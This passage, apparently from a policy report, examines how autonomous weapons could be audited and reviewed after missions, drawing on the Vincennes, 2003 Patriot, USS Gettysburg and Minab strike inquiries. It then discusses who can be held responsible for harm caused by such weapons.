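A manufacturer's engineers know the software best, but their company could lose a contract if the audit goes badly. Military auditors can see classified orders and mission logs, though they may answer to the same commanders who want the weapon in service. A separate national body, with security clearance and a duty to report to parliament, would be more independent. It would need the power to obtain the original logs and suspend a weapon's use. It would also need to choose which missions to examine, because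 a unit that selects its own logs may show even an honest auditor only its best missions.

Foreign inspectors would be the most independent, but states would probably give them the least access. An early sign of this is Türkiye's refusal to let the elements require states to share source code or training data. In September the chair also shortened a paragraph, apparently in the part on accountability, so that it would not interfere in states' "internal matters".

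A national audit body could read the secret records while an international organisation held only their seals. The government then could not give its own auditors an altered log without risking discovery. The international organisation still couldn't tell whether the records were true or whether the national body had judged them fairly. Gubrud and Altmann also wanted a non-governmental monitor like the one that tracks compliance with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. This monitor could compare official claims with witness accounts and other public evidence, but would rarely see the logs.

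No such organisation exists for autonomous weapons, and the November 2026 review conference showed how difficult it may be to create one within the CCW. According to A News, the UN's disarmament chief complained to reporters that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from even reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention.

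## What post-mission review can and cannot do

No international body audits autonomous weapons, so the armed force that used the weapon will usually investigate when something goes wrong. Armed forces have a lot of experience with inquiries, and some of their best-documented ones concern air-defence systems in which computers track aircraft and a person decides whether to fire.

### From the first record to the next mission

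Suppose an armed drone attacks a lorry two kilometres outside its approved area. A full review would go through six stages:

1. Investigators secure the records. They copy the logs of the drone, the operator's console and any drones nearby before somebody overwrites them, and take statements before the witnesses can compare memories.
2. They rebuild the timeline, with every log and statement on one clock.
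3. They compare the timeline with what people approved, including any later changes to the mission limits.
4. They look for causes. If a false satellite signal misled the drone, they also ask why it had no second way of checking its position, and why testers missed this.
5. Commanders or prosecutors decide who, if anyone, is responsible.
6. The armed force changes the software, the training or the permission to use the weapon, then checks that the change works.

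A commander need not wait for the findings before grounding other drones that run the same software.

A unit can debrief its own operators after an ordinary mission. After a death, a senior officer from outside the unit would normally lead the review, with help from engineers and lawyers, and military police would join if they suspected a crime. Armed forces often keep safety inquiries separate from disciplinary ones, because operators who expect punishment have less reason to admit mistakes.

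If only deaths and complaints trigger a review, earlier failures that harmed no one go unexamined until then. Suppose a type of drone leaves its area on one mission in 50 and harms a civilian one in 20 of those times. If reviews wait for known harm, the drones will on average fly 1,000 missions and stray 20 times before the first review begins. If software checks the position log after every mission, investigators will have a case to study after about 50 missions, probably before anyone has been hurt.

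### The tapes and the crew of the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone aboard, about 290 people. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, and its crew mistook the approaching airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data on magnetic tape, and a courier took the tapes to a Navy laboratory within three days. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines the tapes and testimony in a single timeline, with the events from the tapes underlined. The crew's testimony differed from the tapes on important points.

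| | Ship's tapes | Crew's reports and recollections | How investigators accounted for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet when the first missile hit | Falling; several people remembered about 7,800 feet | Stress, or confusion between range and height. The airliner did pass 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the hit |
| Transponder signal | Only the code that the airport had assigned | A military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s | One operator's equipment was still interrogating the area around the airport, where a military aircraft may have replied |
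| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, a few miles off centre | Off the usual line, and apparently moving to attack | The crew had seen earlier airliners keep to the centre line |

The man who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a console that would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit their belief. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers.

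Without the tapes, the inquiry would have had several witnesses who agreed that the aircraft was diving, and a written report from the ship that same day with the same account. But investigators couldn't recover from the tapes what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles. The Americans also had to ask Iran, through diplomats, for the flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list.

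The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* later gave another explanation for the reported descent. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, but the ships' computers then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The 1988 investigators had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships, although their timeline shows an operator calling up track 4474 when it was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. If the later account is right, an exchange between computers in a format that engineers wrote helped to mislead the crew, and a careful inquiry with excellent data missed it.

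Good data did not settle who was to blame either. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, recommended no discipline. His superior, General George Crist, censured the officer who had passed on the reports of a descent without checking his console. Crist thought the last of those reports might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the reports were unlikely to have been decisive. The defence secretary had the censure withdrawn on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the shootdown.

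Fogarty's technical recommendations were more concrete. The large screens that the officers shared could not display altitude in real time, and he asked the Navy to consider showing it there. He also asked the Navy to find a way to make the identification equipment follow whichever aircraft an operator had selected.

The captain of the Vincennes chose the target and turned the firing key, so investigators could ask him why. The case does not test how well they could review the actions of a self-deploying weapon. If a drone had moved itself to a new area, they could ask its operators what they had expected, but they would have only the logs to work out why it moved.

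### The Patriot batteries of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

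The Royal Air Force held its own inquiry alongside the US Army's, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

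The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. One set of identification codes had not been loaded. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.

The British board called the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that its crew worked without full links to headquarters. The battery stayed where people had put it, and people launched the missile, so this case doesn't test self-deployment either.

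US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, which faulted the procedures and rules. If investigators check only whether people obeyed the rules, they can find that everyone did and miss faults in the rules that could cause a similar accident.

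The investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown traced it to operators at two Patriot batteries. Central Command took more than 20 months to release the report, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked at the whole campaign. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, batteries could have had around 2.5 million chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the system misidentified one in a million, it would still have made two or three mistakes. A test programme of a few thousand flights would probably have found none.

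The board also found that an important identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The armed forces therefore had a warning before anyone died but did not act on it firmly enough. The data links that should have let Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships share and match information were "simply not there". Even with access to military briefings, the board often had too little data to establish exact causes.

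Some changes followed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters, better classification software and revised procedures. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted aircrews to check their transponders after every take-off and the Tornado to warn them if the transponder failed. The ministry said it was carrying out the recommendations.

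Training was probably harder to fix. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said crews had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". In January 2005, the Defense Science Board was still calling for more operator control over the system's major actions.

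The computers on the Vincennes had the right altitude, but crew members reported the wrong one. In the Patriot battery, the computer made the wrong classification and the operators trusted it. Investigators therefore need a record of what the operators saw and believed as well as the weapon's log.

### When many weapons share a fault

In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy jets for anti-ship missiles during an attack by Yemen's Houthis. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's findings. The crew of the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. The cruiser soon fired at the second jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The near miss belongs in the inquiry as much as the first launch because it shows that the mistake was repeatable.

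The cruiser's identification system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. A Navy officer told reporters that a related software fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". More than 30 American warships had taken part in sustained combat in the region. The Navy says it has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. According to Janes, the Navy released the investigation on 4 December, nearly a year after the shootdown.

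No post-mission review could have prevented the second launch, because someone had to stop the firing at once. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Autonomous weapons could repeat a mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose 1,000 drones receive the same faulty update, each flies once a day, and the fault causes one unlawful attack in every 1,000 flights. If a review took 47 days, as the Vincennes inquiry did from the shootdown to final approval, the drones would carry out about 47 more unlawful attacks before it ended. Grounding them would prevent these attacks, but an army under attack might refuse to ground most of its fleet. If the fault appeared only under heavy jamming, and all 1,000 drones were jammed on the first night of a war, the damage would be done before a review could begin.

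Shared software does make the remedy quicker. Once engineers have fixed the fault and tested the fix, they can install it on all 1,000 drones much faster than they could retrain 1,000 crews.

### The Minab school

A more recent American inquiry concerns AI-assisted targeting. On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry blamed failures including old intelligence, rushed planning, too much reliance on AI and cuts to civilian-protection staff.

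The site had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images showed changes going back nearly a decade. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says some staff at Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to detect outdated intelligence. They had used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the matter said this had already found some anomalies.

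These accounts are weaker evidence than the Vincennes and Tornado reports because they come from unnamed officials describing an unpublished inquiry. They also do not involve an autonomous weapon. People approved the target, and the missiles struck it. But the approval relied on an outdated description of the place, and self-deployment could cause a similar failure.

The Minab inquiry also reflects poorly on how the United States currently investigates civilian harm. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a general from outside Central Command would lead the inquiry and promised to share the truth. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that by July the results were still unpublished and the military had delayed a related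 intelligence review. In September, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, and it had released no report as of 21 September.

Outsiders published their conclusions first. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. Weapons analysts had already identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk. Fragments can show whose missile hit a building, but establishing what the people who approved the strike knew requires the attacker's records.

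### Why militaries are hard to check

After the Minab strike, the UN human rights office said that "the onus is on the forces that carried out the attack to investigate it" (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). This is practical because those forces have the logs, the witnesses and the engineers, but it also lets them judge their own conduct. Fogarty came from the staff of the command responsible for the Gulf, and the senior officers who endorsed his report placed much of the blame on Iran. An investigator from another command is an improvement, but still belongs to the same armed force.

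Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the result of a review. The military has good reasons to withhold some findings, such as how a Patriot classifies missiles. But the Navy also kept secret any punishments it imposed after the Gettysburg shootdown, although that information is of little use to an enemy. A senior officer said he felt no obligation to publish it.

The Tornado inquiry had an unusual amount of evidence because the people who fired and the people they killed were on the same side. Investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. If a weapon strays across a front line, its wreckage and the witnesses to its attack will probably be on ground its owner does not control.

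Even investigations within one military or between allies can be slow. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee describes a 28-month inquiry into one British tank firing on another in 2003, which the defence ministry then spent four more months considering. In another case, investigators struggled to get American technical data in a format that British systems could use. States that plan to operate autonomous weapons together could avoid this problem by agreeing on a log format beforehand.

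Hindsight affects how investigators judge the people involved. Everyone who read the Vincennes report knew the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty tried to counter this by first setting out the intelligence the ship had received, so readers would begin with roughly what the crew knew. He then judged the captain's decision on the information the captain had used, and called it prudent. The Gettysburg investigators instead judged their captain on "the totality of information available" to him and concluded that his decision was wrong. The Vincennes captain might have fared worse by that standard, because the aircraft's correct altitude was on consoles around him. For autonomous weapons, the choice of standard could decide whether investigators blame a commander who never asked what her weapon might do.

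### Does review keep people in control?

An armed force would be partly right to argue that people remain in control of a self-deploying weapon as long as they review what it does and correct it. Over many missions, reviews can give commanders better information and lead them to set tighter limits, and both are elements of human control. But people also need to be able to judge and interrupt a strike during the attack, and a review after the mission cannot provide that.

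Even the correction depends on the next mission being similar to the last, which it may not be if the weapon keeps learning. If drones communicate through a learned protocol, investigators could also have a timeline that is complete to the millisecond but doesn't explain why a drone left its area. METR's investigators, by contrast, could at least read the messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged.

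The prospect of a review may also deter people from careless use, but it cannot deter a weapon's software. The American cases suggest that this deterrent is uneven. Nobody was disciplined over the Vincennes, and Central Command found that the Patriot crew which shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, but the captain of the Gettysburg lost his command a little over a month after the shootdown. Officers who activate a self-deploying weapon may expect that they can blame its software, unless activating it without firm limits is itself an offence.

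### Who can be held responsible

The "responsibility gap" is the worry that courts could not convict anyone when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains why the gap is hard to close. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions in an attack is not in itself an international crime. Responsibility may also be spread among developers, buyers, planners and commanders, none of whom did enough alone to be guilty.

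Holding the state responsible would remove the need to find a guilty individual, but as Bo and colleagues point out, it can be unclear whether an unintended incident breached humanitarian law at all. If a fault caused a drone to strike a village, its owner might call the deaths a tragic accident and say that nobody could reasonably have found the fault. A review can check this claim by establishing what the tests covered, which warnings engineers gave and who dismissed them.

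Another reply relies on command responsibility, under which commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits weapons badly because a drone cannot commit a crime. But activating the weapon is the commander's own act, and a review can use the authorisation records and the information on her screen to establish what she knew at the time.

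A review can also change what the next commander knows. The first time a type of drone leaves its area when jammed, the commander may truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen it. Once investigators have reported the fault, a commander who sends the same drone where it may be jammed has accepted a known risk. But prosecutors would have to prove that the findings reached the commander, which is difficult if the armed force has kept them secret.
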